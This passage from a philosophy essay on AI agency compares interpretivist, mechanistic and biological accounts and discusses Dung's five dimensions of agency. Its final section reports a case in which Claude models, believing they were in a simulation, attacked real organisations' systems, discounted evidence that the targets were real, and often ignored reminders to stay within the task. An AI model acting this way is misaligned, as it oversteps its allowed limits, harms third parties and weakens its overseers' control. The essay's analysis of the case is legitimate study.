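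*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes a different compromise, under which we can follow ordinary practice in attributing undemanding states such as knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, unless we find a reason not to, but should be more cautious about attributing consciousness. This gives a lot of weight to ordinary practice, even though a five-minute video can change it.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives up the single question and scores systems on five dimensions:

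- *Goal-directedness*: it seeks out certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. At a higher level, it works out which action has the best expected outcome.
- *Autonomy*: it starts acting without anyone prompting it and, at a higher level, relies on what it has learned.
- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without a person in between.
- *Planning*: it has learned to value steps that pay off only later.
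- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons, and can reflect on them and revise them.

A pocket calculator scores zero on goal-directedness because it doesn't keep seeking any state, while a chess engine has a little. Systems trained by reinforcement learning can plan. ChatGPT, as Dung describes it, has neither autonomy nor efficacy, because it responds only when prompted and can only produce text for someone else to act on. If developers connect the same network to tools through a harness, it gains efficacy without any change to its weights. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has very little efficacy but scores highly on everything else.

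Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on all five of his dimensions and higher on at least one. It might therefore be impossible to rank a chess engine that starts its own games against a chat model that can reflect on its reasons. Accepting that some systems can't be ranked is reasonable. The choice of five dimensions is harder to justify, given that Chai and Railton list seven capacities and MacDermott and colleagues discuss eight dimensions.

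Dung also follows Dennett in treating minimal goal-directedness as an objective pattern that makes attributing goals useful, and holds that nothing without it is an agent. Block's lookup table would meet this condition, so a realist about mechanism would reject the account at this first step. An interpretivist would be happier with the step but would have to accept that there is much more to agency. Beyond this minimum, Dung leaves open whether the five dimensions capture what agency really is or are just a useful way to compare systems. We can therefore use the account to describe a coding agent in detail, but not to determine whether its agency is objective.

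### When the verdicts make a practical difference

Suppose two coding systems have identical records, but one searches for ways to pass the tests and the other relies on learned responses to error messages. An interpretivist who looks only at the record will treat them alike. A realist about mechanism may call only the first an agent and will expect the two to behave differently on unfamiliar tasks.

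If two systems would behave alike on every possible task but only one had a single representation of its goal, researchers could still tell them apart by altering that representation. An interpretivist can accept this result and say that it shows how the systems work, not whether they are agents. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that evidence from a model's internals can't settle whether it has beliefs or desires without evidence from its behaviour.

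The views also diverge once we understand a system completely. Suppose researchers reduce a gridworld network to one rule, "move right unless there is a wall, then move up", which predicts every move. Nobody then needs the intentional stance to predict what the network will do. *AI Wellbeing* attributes to Dennett the condition that treating a system as a believer must explain it *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. If "better" means better than any other explanation we have so far, the network stopped being an agent when the researchers found the rule, which is absurd. If it means better than any other explanation there is, including those nobody has found, the researchers discovered that the network never was an agent.

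A complete explanation can be long. If the only full account of a coding agent lists billions of weights, describing its behavior in terms of a goal is still simpler, so an interpretivist can still call it an agent. For a realist about mechanism, full understanding could even strengthen the case for agency, since researchers might find that the system actually compares outcomes.

The disagreement is reversed for earthworms. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that even an interpretationist would credit earthworms with beliefs and desires, because their behavior probably has simpler mechanical or neurological explanations. On the biological view, an earthworm is an agent even if its behavior has a simple explanation, because it has to keep itself alive.

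### What it means to call a model reckless

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of security tests in which its Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. In July, the company had said that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation. In September, it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

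For an interpretivist, this is a claim about which beliefs and desires best predict the behaviour, and Anthropic's experiments with one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, help to choose between them. When researchers added evidence that the targets were real, the model admitted more often that they might be but carried on much as before. It should have held back if it had sincerely believed in the simulation and cared about real harm. When researchers told it outright that a target was real, it always abandoned its original route, which it would have had no reason to do if it had not cared at all. The best prediction seems to come from supposing that it wanted to finish the task and treated anything short of proof as permission to continue, which can fairly be called reckless.

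Another result fits this description less well. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. An agent that had decided to obey the reminder would not normally change its mind so quickly. A tendency to continue what it was already doing predicts this drop better than any belief or desire.

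A realist about mechanism takes "discounted evidence" to describe something that happened inside the model, for example that it represented the targets as real but its reasoning didn't reflect this. The experiments give this reading limited support. Separate copies of the model, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but the original model clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. This shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but it doesn't show that it did so at the time. Anthropic also studied the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence that it was less sure than it sounded.

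People who think an agent must have its own purposes can point out that Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the assigned task. They can still call the models reckless, since a courier can drive recklessly while delivering someone else's parcel. On the biological view, "reckless" can't mean quite the same thing for the models as for the courier, who might die in a crash, because the models had nothing to lose and put only other people at risk.
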